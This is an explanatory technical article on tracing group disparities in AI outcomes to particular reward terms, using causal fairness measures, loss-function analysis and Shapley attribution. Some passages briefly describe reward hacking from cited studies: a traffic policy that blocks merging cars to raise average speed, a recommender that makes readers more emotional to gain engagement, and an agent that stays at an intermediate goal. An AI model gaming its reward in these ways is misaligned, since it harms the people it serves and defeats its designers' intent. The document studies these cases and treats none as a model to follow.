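# Tracing Group Disparities in an AI System's Outcomes to Specific Reward Terms

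## Reward terms, group disparities and the causal questions that connect them

A reward function is the quantity that designers build an AI system to maximise, and it usually combines several measurements. The reward for a traffic controller may combine short journeys with smooth driving, and the reward for a content recommender may combine clicks with reading time. Loss functions, which a system minimises, are rewards with the sign reversed. Prediction targets and published allocation scores play much the same role in systems that people wouldn't describe as reward-driven. A system that maximises its combined reward well can still leave some groups of people worse off than others, and the people affected then have reason to ask which part of the reward caused the gap. This is hard to answer because the gap is a single number that many things could have produced.

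Many rewards fit one formula, a weighted sum of K terms:

R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + ... + wK·rK

Each term r has its own input (a journey time, a click, a test score), and its weight w fixes how much it counts. The weights, written together as w, lead to a policy π(w), the rule by which the system chooses its actions from what it observes. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected R. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the same construction, with total utility as the sum of separate utility variables. Under the policy, people receive outcomes Y, and the group disparity is the difference in average outcome between two groups:

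D(w) = E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0], under π(w)

Here A is the protected attribute, such as race or sex, and E is an average. The outcome Y does not have to appear in R.

D(w) is less well behaved than R. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes neither the policy nor the gap. If the system chooses from a finite list of policies, the gap stays constant while the weights move within some range, then jumps when a different policy becomes best. Where two policies tie, D has more than one value. Real training only approximates the best policy, so researchers estimate D(w) by training at several settings of the weights. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) does this in a simulated game, comparing a standard learning algorithm with a version that adds fairness penalties. For various settings of the two penalty weights, the disparity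 fell by up to 50–60% relative to training with both at zero.

### How a term can be misspecified

A reward term is misspecified when it departs from what its designers or the affected people want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines misspecification formally. Training uses a proxy reward in place of an unobserved true objective, and the proxy is misspecified whenever it ranks outputs differently from the true objective. A proxy can therefore give the wrong values without being misspecified, provided it ranks outputs correctly. The paper calls the true value minus the proxy value the "proxy gap".

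Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine faulty rewards in four simulated settings (traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game) and sorted the faults into wrong weights, wrong measures and wrong scope. With a few additions, the ways a term can go wrong are these:

- Wrong weight: a traffic reward counts commute time and acceleration, but counts acceleration too little, so emissions rise.
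- Wrong proxy: average speed stands in for commute time.
- Wrong scope: a city monitors speed only on highways, and congestion moves to local streets.
- Wrong time horizon: a recommender earns reward for today's clicks, though its designers care whether people still value the service next year.
- Wrong functional form: a penalty counts every missed appointment alike, though the third in a row does far more harm than the first.
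- Missing term: a pandemic policy weighs health against the economy and ignores the political cost of early restrictions.
- A means rewarded as an end: an intermediate step earns a little reward of its own, and the system stays there instead of going on to the goal.
- Mistaken feedback: a human rater approves a credible-sounding summary that leaves out the key points.

The example of the rater's mistake comes from *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues. Rewards learned from people's preferences can contain this kind of error throughout. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models such a reward as r = α·q + (1 − α)·s, where q is true acceptability, s is some feature raters happened to favour, and α runs from 0 to 1.

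The average-speed case shows a wrong reward term producing a gap between groups. In that simulation, cars join a highway from an on-ramp. Smaller policy models let these cars merge, but larger ones stopped them altogether, because the cars already on the highway outnumber them and move faster when nobody joins. Average speed rose, but so did average commute time, because the cars on the ramp stayed stuck. Pan and colleagues could identify the faulty term because they had written both the true reward and the proxy.

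The size of an error in a reward poorly predicts its consequences. The reward was wrong in all nine cases, but the true reward dropped in only five. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example in which even a small reward for an intermediate goal leads to a policy that keeps the agent at that goal indefinitely.

### Two questions about one gap

Suppose a school uses a system to allocate tutoring. The system sets each pupil's weekly minutes, m, based on h, the number of the last ten sessions the pupil attended. The reward has three terms: expected test gain, 2·h·m, with weight w1; a bonus for serving reliable attenders, h·m, with weight w2; and the cost of tutors' time, −m²/2, with weight 1. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives the best choice, m = (2·w1 + w2)·h. With w1 = 1 and w2 = 3, every pupil gets 5h minutes. Pupils from an outlying district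 have longer bus journeys and attended 6 sessions on average, while pupils in town attended 8. The outlying pupils therefore get an average of 30 minutes a week and the town pupils get 40.

The path question is by which paths the protected attribute (here the district) affects the outcome under the current policy. The district affects the outcome only through attendance, which accounts for the whole ten-minute gap. There is no direct effect because the system has no data on where a pupil lives.

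One can also ask how the gap would change if one term changed and the system optimised again. Call this the reward question. Without the attendance bonus the best policy is 2h minutes and the gap shrinks to 4. Without the test-gain term it is 3h minutes and the gap is 6. The answer "attendance" to the path question was correct, but it could not separate these two terms, because both take attendance as an input. (Nor could the policy alone, since any weights with the same value of 2·w1 + w2 produce it.)

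### Causal models and the effects defined on them

Answering the path question requires a model of what causes what. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) uses the standard one, the structural causal model. It has four parts: background variables U from outside the model, observed variables V, a function for each observed variable that determines its value from its direct causes, and a probability distribution over U. In the tutoring case, one function determines attendance from district and background factors, and another determines minutes from attendance. A graph of the model has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

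An intervention, written do(A = a), replaces the function for A with the constant a and leaves the other functions alone. The counterfactual Y(a) is the value that Y would then take for a particular person, with that person's background factors unchanged. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) calculates it by inferring the background factors from what has been observed about the person, changing the function for A, and then recomputing everything downstream. When A is race, the notation is used to separate the routes by which race and an outcome come to be associated, not to propose changing anyone's race.

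The total effect is the average change in outcome when the attribute changes for everyone:

TE = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

The total effect can differ sharply from the disparity. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, imagine a system that decides which teachers to fire. They compare teachers whose classes started the year with high scores and teachers whose classes started with low ones. Both groups are fired at the same rate, 5.8%, so D = 0. The school's neighbourhood is a confounder because it affects both the pupils' starting level and the firing decision. When an intervention sets the starting level independently of the neighbourhood, the rates are about 4.4% for teachers given high-scoring classes and 13% for those given low-scoring ones. The total effect is therefore about −8.6 percentage points, which confounding had cancelled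 exactly. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, in general, the observed gap equals the total effect plus a part due to confounding.

Mediation analysis splits the total effect by route. A mediator M is a variable on a causal path between A and Y. Let Y(1, M(0)) be the outcome with the attribute at 1 while the mediator keeps the value it would have had with the attribute at 0. Then the natural direct effect (NDE) and the natural indirect effect (NIE) are

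NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

NIE = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

and they add up to the total effect. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, illustrate them with a trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and sent 552 others a booklet. The outcome was depressive symptoms and the mediator was finding work. The direct effect is the change in symptoms from the invitation if each person's job status stayed as it would have been with the booklet. The indirect effect is the change that comes from the difference in job status alone, with everyone invited.

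A path-specific effect isolates a narrower route. The workshops might also raise confidence, L, which helps people find work and improves their mood in other ways. The effect through work but not through confidence is

PSE = E[Y(0, L(0), M(1, L(0)))] − E[Y(0)]

Only the arrow from invitation to work carries the new value, and everything else stays as it was with the booklet. Such quantities combine two incompatible states of one person, so estimating them requires assumptions that no experiment can check.

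The same split applies to algorithmic scores. In Broward County, Florida, a risk tool labelled non-white defendants high-risk 9 percentage points more often than white defendants. Plečko and Bareinboim list three possible sources of this gap: a direct effect of race on the prediction, an indirect effect through juvenile and prior offence counts, and an association between race and age or sex. Even after the split, an average can hide opposite effects in different groups. In their constructed hiring example, young women are 20 percentage points less likely to get the job than young men, while older men are 20 percentage points less likely to get it than older women. These differences cancel out, so the natural direct effect is zero even though gender enters every decision.

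Counterfactual fairness applies to individuals. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for a person with features x and attribute a,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. Their example is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, for reasons unrelated to how they drive. An insurer that charges more for red cars charges some people more because of their race, and the equation fails.

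*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes a score based on this idea, the fraction of people whose predicted label would change if their attribute changed. It points out that such measures do not apply directly where demographic records are incomplete. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) raises the more basic objection that somebody has to choose which counterfactual worlds count as close to the actual one. The modeller must decide what else about a person changes when their race changes, and the result depends on that decision.

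### Why a path does not name a term

Everitt and colleagues draw diagrams with ordinary variables, a decision variable and utility variables, which represent the reward terms. Once the agent selects a policy, the policy supplies the decision's function and the diagram becomes an ordinary structural causal model, on which all the effects above are defined. Utility variables have no outgoing arrows, so no path from the protected attribute to a person's outcome can pass through a reward term. A path may pass through the variable that a term measures, such as attendance in the tutoring case, but this does not show the term's influence on the outcome, because the reward acts through the selection of the policy, which mediation analysis takes as given.

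Answering the reward question requires a model that includes this earlier stage. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds a variable for each decision rule and for the parameters of everything else, including the utilities. An arrow can then run from the parameters of a utility to the decision rule. The paper distinguishes post-policy interventions, which are made after the policy is in place and leave it fixed, from pre-policy interventions, to which agents can respond with new policies. The path question concerns post-policy changes, while the reward question concerns a pre-policy change to one utility. Ward and colleagues give a practical test for an arrow between two such variables, which is to change one, retrain with the rest held fixed, and see whether the other differs.

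Hammond and colleagues model a worker who decides whether to go to university and a firm's hiring system that decides whether to offer the worker a job. Half of all workers are hard-working. If someone forces the worker to attend and the hiring system does not know, the worker's expected wellbeing is −1.5 or 3.5, depending on which equilibrium the two sides were in. If a lottery fills the university places and the hiring system can adapt, a degree no longer indicates that a worker is hard-working, so the best hiring rule is to offer everyone a job, and expected wellbeing is 4.25. The two interventions differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they show how much a result can depend on a hiring rule that a fixed-policy analysis would hold constant.

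The most direct way to answer the reward question is ablation: remove or replace term k, optimise again and compare.

Effect of term k = D(w) − D(w with wk = 0)

In the tutoring case, the two attendance terms have effects of 4 and 6 minutes on the gap, which sum to the full 10. This sum depends on minutes being linear in the weights. Where the policy jumps from one plan to another, removing either of two terms might close the whole gap, or the gap might stay the same until both are removed.

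Part of the answer is sometimes available without retraining. Everitt and colleagues consider a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their example, race influences which school a student attends, and the school influences later grades, while gender influences neither. They prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when all optimal policies respond to it, and they give a test for whether a causal graph allows this. Here, a reward for accuracy can create an incentive to respond to race, through the school, but not to gender. The method needs a correct graph and does not measure how strong an incentive is. To fix the problem, they propose withholding the school from the predictor, which leaves the reward unchanged.

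### Other causes of the same gap

That repair works because D depends not only on w but also on the training data, the inputs, how widely the system explored, the people it serves, the environment and what users do. Changing any of these other factors can change the measured gap even if the reward stays the same.

Training data may reflect how groups were treated in the past. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests, and segregated housing ties neighbourhood to race, so a model that fits the records perfectly will rate some groups as more criminal even if all groups offend at the same rate. This problem could equally be described as misspecification, with arrests as a bad proxy for crime.

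Unfairness caused by a missing feature is easier to identify, because adding the feature can remove it without any change to the loss function. In a linear version of the red-car example, predicting accidents from colour alone is counterfactually unfair, but predicting them from colour and race together is fair, because the model can then separate aggressive driving from a taste for red cars. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* that, under losses such as squared error, for which the best prediction is the expected label, giving the model the protected attribute always removes the incentive to add to the gap already in the labels.

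Insufficient exploration can cause a disparity in systems that learn by trial. Such a system may try an option on a few people from a small group, get a poor result by chance, and seldom try it on that group again. More trials would narrow the gap without any change to the reward.

Some differences predate the system. Prejudiced employers may leave one group with fewer jobs and hence more loan defaults, and even a perfect forecast of default would reproduce that difference. The layout of the environment can also create differences. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) includes a test problem in which rewards are attached to places on a map and each place belongs to a group. Without constraints, the best plan is to go to a place belonging to one particular group and stay there, for an average reward of at most 0.3. A training method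 that guaranteed every group at least 0.04 reached that minimum within a few rounds, and higher minimums reduced total reward more.

Users' behaviour also feeds back into what the system shows them. Ward and colleagues note that people read a post before deciding whether to like it, so a recommender can gain engagement by making its readers more emotional. If one group reacts more strongly than another, the same reward will give the two groups different content. Users may also change their habits when they learn that the system has changed. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the pre-policy and post-policy distinction to interventions that only some agents can see, which is usually the case when a company changes a reward without announcing it.

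### The need for a standard

An ablation can establish that a reward term contributes six minutes to a gap, but not whether those six minutes are an error. That depends on what the outcome should have been, which cannot be inferred from the gap itself. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) defines a reward as misspecified when the policy it leads to fails to meet the user's expectations. Plečko and Bareinboim reach a similar position in their work on fairness. They argue that data from an unfair world cannot supply the target for a fair one, so somebody has to define a new "ground truth", which they regard as normative work.

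The decision maker's purpose matters too. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) compares two universities that draw different information from an applicant's choice of department. It explains that they differ in fairness because one may have an incentive to infer gender from that choice and the other has none. The paper also lists the need to know the decision maker's objectives as a limitation of the method.

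A gap of zero does not prove that the reward is sound either. If the pupils from the outlying district had attended as often as the others, their minutes would have matched at every value of w2, however foolish the attendance bonus was. With the actual attendance figures, whether the bonus is a mistake depends on the school's aim. If the school wants the largest gain in test scores for the tutors' time, and the test-gain term measures that correctly, then 4 of the 10 minutes follow from that aim and the bonus accounts for the other 6. If it wants every pupil to have the same amount of tutoring, both the bonus and the test-gain term are misspecified. If it meant to favour reliable attenders to this degree, no term is misspecified, though parents in the outlying district may well think the school should change its aim.

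## A hiring test: how the form of the loss creates a gap between groups

A system with only one reward term can still widen a gap between groups, because of that term's functional form. Ashurst and colleagues show this with a model that predicts whether job applicants will pass a hiring test. The model sees only each applicant's degree. Of the men, 80% have maths degrees and 20% have statistics degrees, and for women it is the other way round. Maths graduates pass the test 51% of the time and statistics graduates 49%, whatever their gender. The true pass rates are therefore almost equal:

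men: 0.8 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.506

women: 0.2 × 0.51 + 0.8 × 0.49 = 0.494

The gap is 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points.

Suppose the developers train the model with zero-one loss, which counts 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. If an applicant passes with probability p, the best rule is to predict a pass whenever p is above one half. The model then predicts that every maths graduate will pass and every statistics graduate will fail. It predicts a pass for 80% of men and 20% of women, a gap of 0.6, which is fifty times the real gap. With equal numbers of men and women, this rule is right 51% of the time, only one percentage point more than predicting that everybody passes, which would leave no gap.

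With squared error, (Y − Ŷ)², the prediction Ŷ can be any number between 0 and 1. The expected loss for an applicant is p(1 − Ŷ)² + (1 − p)Ŷ², which is smallest at Ŷ = p. The model now predicts 0.51 for maths graduates and 0.49 for statistics graduates, and the gap is back to 0.012. The applicants, the input and the true results are the same, so the form of the loss accounts for the whole change in the gap.

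Write D(Y) for the disparity in true results, which serve as the training labels, and D(Ŷ) for the disparity in predictions. The introduced total variation is the difference in their sizes:

ITV = |D(Ŷ)| − |D(Y)|

It is 0.588 under zero-one loss and 0 under squared error. A negative value means that the predictions differ less between groups than the labels do. Equalised odds, a common fairness check, would not distinguish the two losses. Its general form requires predictions to be independent of group among people with the same true result, and both versions of the model fail it.

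### When an optimal predictor may widen the gap

Ashurst and colleagues use a causal graph that includes the prediction and the loss, U, to work out which systems can have this problem. In the hiring graph, gender affects degree, and degree affects both the true test result and the prediction, which together determine the loss. Two variables are d-connected if the graph has an open path through which one could carry information about the other. Fixing a variable in the middle of a chain closes the path, so once we know the degree, gender adds no information about the test result. Fixing a common effect of two causes opens a path between them. For example, if a student fails a test, learning that the test was easy makes it more likely that the student prepared badly.

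A feature is requisite if it is d-connected to the loss when the prediction and all the other features are fixed. An optimal predictor can ignore the rest. With F for the set of features and ⊥ for the absence of d-connection, the first criterion asks for a feature W such that

W ∈ F, not (W ⊥ U | Ŷ, F∖{W}), and not (W ⊥ A)

The condition requires a feature that may matter for the prediction and is connected to the protected attribute. Degree is such a feature in the hiring graph. If a graph has such a feature, some choice of loss, functions and probabilities on that graph makes every optimal predictor widen the gap. If it has none, at least one optimal predictor never widens the gap.

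A stricter criterion applies to losses for which the expected label is an optimal prediction. Ashurst and colleagues call these P-admissible, and they include squared error and cross-entropy, a common loss for training classifiers. Every optimal predictor can widen the gap under such a loss only if, in addition,

A ∉ F and not (A ⊥ U | F)

The predictor must lack the protected attribute, and the graph must allow the attribute to improve the predictions. The theorem establishes that these conditions are necessary, but not that they are sufficient. The hiring graph does not meet the second condition because degree blocks the only path from gender to the test result.

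The example of a music course does meet them. Women and men have the same mix of high and low aptitude. In the final test, 95% of high-aptitude students and 5% of low-aptitude students pass, so there is no gender gap in the labels. The model predicts this result from an initial test. All high-aptitude men pass the initial test, but only 90% of high-aptitude women do, and 5% of low-aptitude students of either gender pass. The predictions differ between men and women by 0.05 under zero-one loss and by 0.04 under squared error. Failing the initial test is weaker evidence of low aptitude for a woman than for a man, but a model without access to students' gender has to give both the same score.

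Giving the model the student's gender closes the gap under squared error. Students who failed the initial test all had a prediction of about 0.1, and now women get 0.14 and men 0.05. (The paper prints 0.01 for these men, but its stated rates give 0.05.) Under any P-admissible loss, the optimal prediction E[Y | F] now takes the group into account, and averaging it within a group gives back that group's average label:

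E[Ŷ | A = a] = E[ E[Y | F] | A = a ] = E[Y | A = a]

Women who passed the initial test lose by the change, going from 0.905 to 0.903, because the test is less accurate for women. Ashurst and colleagues accept that talented women might find this unfair.

Meeting a criterion shows only that an incentive is possible. The paper reports how often one arises in 1,000 random six-variable models that met each criterion. Introduced total variation exceeded 0.01 in 20% of the models under zero-one loss, and in 16% of those that met the stricter criterion under P-admissible loss. The number of variables and the density of arrows made little difference. These figures show that the effect doesn't depend on hand-picked numbers, but they don't estimate how common it is in practice, because random models are not a sample of real systems.

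### Rounding a score into a decision

Squared error keeps the hiring gap at 0.012 only while the predictions remain probabilities. An employer who accepts everyone scoring above 0.5 turns them back into zeros and ones, which brings back the gap of 0.6. Accepting each applicant at random with the predicted probability would avoid this, but few employers would want to hire that way.

Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much the cut-off contributes. For a score S and a cut-off t, they define the margin complement

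M = 1(S ≥ t) − S

where 1(S ≥ t) equals 1 if the score reaches the cut-off and 0 otherwise. M is the amount by which rounding moves a person's score. They then divide the gap in decisions into a part inherited from the labels and a part due to M, separately for the direct, indirect and confounded routes. In their simplest example a company used to hire 49% of women and 51% of men. A rounded optimal score rejects all the women and accepts all the men, so 2 points of the 100-point gap come from the labels and 98 from rounding.

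They also applied the method to the Broward County risk tool. Race had no statistically detectable direct effect on reoffending but had a significant one on the tool's predictions, and rounding contributed on all three routes. They think regulators should specify whether a firm may pass on only the differences in its labels or also the differences that rounding adds.

Rounding does the most damage when the features are weak predictors of the label. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) finds that even the best possible classifier may unavoidably amplify an imbalance between classes if its features separate them weakly. Rounded gaps are also hard to estimate, because small errors in a score can flip decisions near the cut-off, as *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) points out. In the hiring test, everyone's score is near the cut-off. If the training data included 2,500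 maths graduates, their observed pass rate would fall below 50% about one time in six, and the model would then predict that all maths graduates fail.

### Introduced effects along one path

Introduced total variation compares totals, so it can miss a problem on a single path. In another example from Ashurst and colleagues, a model predicts reviewers' résumé scores from the applicant's degree alone. The reviewers value both degrees at 5 points, but they add a point for men and subtract one for women. Since 80% of the maths graduates are men and 80% of the statistics graduates are women, the best predictions under squared error are 5.6 for maths and 4.4 for statistics, which means the model gives statistics a lower score because more women study it.

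The introduced path-specific effect makes the comparison for a chosen set of paths:

PSIE = |PSE(Ŷ)| − |PSE(Y)|

Gender's effect through degree is zero on the reviewers' scores and 0.72 on the predictions, so the PSIE is 0.72. The total gap fell from 2 points in the scores to 0.72 in the predictions, so the ITV is −1.28. An auditor who considered degree a fair criterion and looked only at totals would have found nothing wrong. A graph allows every optimal predictor to have a positive PSIE exactly when one of the chosen paths follows the arrows from the protected attribute, through a requisite feature, to the prediction. Ashurst and colleagues warn that methods for suppressing an effect along an "unfair" path can shift it onto a path that people regard as fair.

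Adding gender as an input would remove the penalty on statistics degrees, but the model would copy the reviewers' bias in full and the gap would return to 2 points. The remedy that worked in the music course would make this model worse because the reviewers' scores were unfair.

### Using the two gaps as a diagnosis

Someone trying to explain a gap can vary the loss and the inputs separately. On the stated rates, optimal predictors give these gaps between men and women:

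| | Hiring test | Music test |
|---|---|---|
| True results | 0.012 | 0 |
| Zero-one loss | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Zero-one loss, gender as an input | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Squared error | 0.012 | 0.04 |
| Squared error, gender as an input | 0.012 | 0 |

The loss is clearly responsible for the gap in the hiring test, but responsibility is harder to assign in the music test. There, changing the loss alone removes 0.01 of the gap and adding gender as an input alone removes none of it, but doing both removes all of it. The gap therefore can't be divided into a share due to the loss and a share due to the missing input.

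Real models also fall short of the optimum. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers with cross-entropy. They created two artificial groups by inverting some images, more often in one class than in the other. The networks consistently amplified the resulting gap in the labels, unless the imbalance was absent or nearly total. Networks with very low or very high capacity amplified it more than those in between, and the amplification varied greatly during training. Hall and colleagues measured rounded predictions, to which the guarantee for P-admissible losses does not apply. But an optimal predictor would not change with the size of the network or the length of training, so much of this variation must come from imperfect learning.

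Group size can matter too. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which studies automated scoring of English language learners, attributes amplification to their small share of the training data. The model may learn to associate the phrasing typical of high-scoring native speakers with proficiency. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a positive ITV that the loss is the cause. This is clearest for a model trained on squared error with the protected attribute as an input. An optimal predictor would then have an ITV of zero, so any excess points to imperfect training, limited data or a mismatch between the training and test populations.

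The graphical criteria are useful when a system does not exist yet or its owner keeps the outputs secret. They can rule out an incentive if the graph is right, but confirming one requires data. Measuring ITV doesn't require a graph, but measuring a PSIE usually does.

Both measures use the labels as the standard. If the label is the wrong target, as cost was for a health-risk score in US hospitals, the ITV can be zero in a badly misspecified system. The labels can also come from an unrepresentative sample. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, consider data in which whether a person appears depends on both their result and their group. That would happen in the hiring test if women who failed were more likely than men who failed to have their records deleted. Even the best predictor for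 such data may give the same score to a man and a woman whose true chances differ, and nobody could detect this from the data without knowing how people were selected.

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) noted that "minimal work exists" on when fair labels fail to produce a fair model. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) has since extended the comparison of real and predicted gaps to generative models. A hiring predictor replaces only the process that produces the test result, but a language model may also have its own version of the relationship between gender and degree. Plečko's method replaces the real processes with the model's, one at a time, and records how each replacement changes the gap along each causal route.

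Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, test the reward itself. Their test requires someone to first name the "essential" features, those that would be legitimate to use even if they correlated with the protected attribute. They call the reward fair if a decision-maker who knows those features could not raise the best achievable expected reward by also knowing the protected attribute.

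For the Broward County data, Jørgensen and colleagues chose the seriousness of the charge as the essential feature and squared error on predicted risk as the loss. This loss failed the test because knowing a defendant's race improved the predictions. They then added a penalty on predicted risk for African-American defendants, just large enough that knowing race no longer helped. These defendants' average predicted risk fell from 0.56 to 0.44, while that of Caucasian defendants stayed at 0.43. The mean squared error rose from 0.205 to 0.215, compared with 0.250 when everyone gets the same score. They leave open how much unfairness in practice comes from suboptimal policies rather than from unfair rewards.

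Their test would not have caught the fault in the hiring example. With degree as the essential feature, zero-one loss and squared error both pass because gender adds nothing once the degree is known. But one of them produces a gap of 0.6 between the groups.

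## A triage rule with two reward terms: when behaviour cannot show which term is at fault

The hiring predictor had a single loss, so swapping that loss was enough to measure its contribution. When two reward terms rise and fall together, the same kind of test can implicate both or neither. In a constructed example, a triage agent decides which patients get a treatment. The term r1 is 1 if a patient has a diagnosis on file and 0 if not, and r2 is 1 if a doctor has referred the patient and 0 if not. The agent earns r1 + r2 − k for treating someone, where k is the cost of treatment, and nothing for turning someone away. It therefore treats a patient when r1 + r2 exceeds k. Every patient in this population has either both a diagnosis and a referral or neither, and those with both make up 60% of group A and 20% of group B.

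The agent treats only the patients who score 2, whether k is 1.5 or 0.5. The disparity is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 in both cases, so we can't distinguish them from records of who got treatment, but we can by ablating the reward terms. When k is 1.5, a patient needs both terms to exceed k, so removing either one ends the disparity by ending all treatment. When k is 0.5, one term is enough, so removing one changes nothing and the disparity ends only when both are removed.

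### Two ways to divide the blame

Ablating the terms one at a time is a form of leave-one-out attribution, and *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) points out that the resulting amounts may not add up to the total. In the triage case they sum to 0.8 at k = 1.5, twice the actual gap, and to 0 at k = 0.5.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, always adds up. Put the terms into the reward one at a time, note how much each one changes the gap when it arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) uses it to divide a group disparity among a model's input features. If v(S) is the gap when the reward contains only the terms in S, the share of the first of two terms is

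φ1 = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

At k = 1.5 this is ½(0 − 0) + ½(0.4 − 0) = 0.2. At k = 0.5 it is ½(0.4 − 0) + ½(0.4 − 0.4) = 0.2.

| | k = 1.5 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap with both terms | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gap with one term | 0 | 0.4 |
| Gap with neither term | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out, each term | 0.4 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out, sum | 0.8 | 0 |
| Shapley value, each term | 0.2 | 0.2 |

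A leave-one-out figure predicts the effect of removing one term, keeping everything else and optimising again, and it is correct in both columns. A Shapley value is a share of a total. Here, a value of 0.2 does not predict the effect of any removal, because no removal in this example changes the gap by 0.2. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) restates the four axioms that uniquely determine the shares: they add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never makes a difference gets nothing, and the shares in a sum of two games are the sums of the shares in each. For the triage agent, the first two axioms give each term 0.2 whatever k is, so the split can't show whether one term would have been enough.

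Critics of both leave-one-out and the Shapley value focus on the redundant case, where either item would be enough. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) objects that leave-one-out gives zero to two parts of a model that play an identical and critical role if only one of them is necessary. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds the same problem in teams of language-model agents when every agent has a clone that can do its work. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) objects that the Shapley value is positive for each of two models that give identical responses, even though either could be removed without loss. Its example has the same structure as the k = 0.5 case. Both complaints are fair, but they concern different questions. Someone deciding which term to delete needs to know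 that deleting only one will do nothing, while someone listing everything that sustains the gap would be wrong to omit both terms.

*MinShap* (2026) replaces the average with a minimum to detect redundancy, and guarantees the result under a condition it calls null monotonicity. A minimum would not separate the cases in the triage example either, because each term's smallest contribution is 0 at both values of k, even though neither term is redundant at k = 1.5.

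The answers also depend on how a term is removed. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) compares methods that disagree because they switch a feature off in different ways. Suppose the clinic removes the diagnosis term by giving everyone a 1 for it instead of a 0. At k = 1.5, the patients with referrals still reach 2, the others reach only 1, and the gap stays at 0.4. At k = 0.5, everybody now gets treatment and the gap disappears. Both leave-one-out results are the reverse of those from giving everyone a 0. If the clinic has a fixed number of places to fill, it will lower the threshold after dropping a term, and at k = 1.5 the original gap will return.

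As in the tutoring example, the size of a term's share doesn't show whether the term is a mistake. Even if a referral is a sound sign of medical need and an old diagnosis isn't, both rules assign the two terms equal shares.

### Potential shaping

A different set of patients could separate the two triage terms. When an agent acts over several steps, reward shaping (adding extra rewards to help it learn faster) creates a further ambiguity, which remains even if all its choices are recorded. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

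Suppose an action takes the agent from state s to state s′, and rewards lose value with delay, so that a reward one step later counts γ times as much, with γ between 0 and 1. Assign every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for each step

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a sequence of states s0, s1, s2 and so on, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)] + ...

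Every potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and the sum after n steps is γⁿΦ(sn) − Φ(s0). If the potentials are bounded, the first part shrinks to zero as n grows. The remaining −Φ(s0) depends on where the agent started, not on what it did. Every policy's return from that state therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same.

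A small case confirms it. A patient is waiting, and an agent with γ = 0.9 can treat at once for a reward of 1, or run a test for a reward of 0 and treat at the next step for a reward of 1.5. Testing first is worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, so the agent tests. Now give the waiting state a potential of 1, the tested state 3 and the finished state 0. The rewards become

treat at once: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0

test: 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7

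treat after the test: 1.5 + 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −1.5

Testing first is now worth 1.7 − 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.35 and treating at once is worth 0. Both values have fallen by 1, so testing is still ahead by 0.35.

Deleting the reward for testing has different effects under these two rewards. In the original, testing earns nothing, so the deletion changes nothing. In the shaped version, the deletion removes 1.7, testing first becomes worth −1.35, and the agent treats everyone immediately. Before the deletion, the agent behaves identically under both rewards, so an auditor can't tell by watching it whether a bonus for tests has caused a gap in waiting times.

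Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, shaping of this kind is the only change that is safe without further assumptions about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens that result by treating shaping as a gradient, like the difference in height between two points, which is the same by every route.

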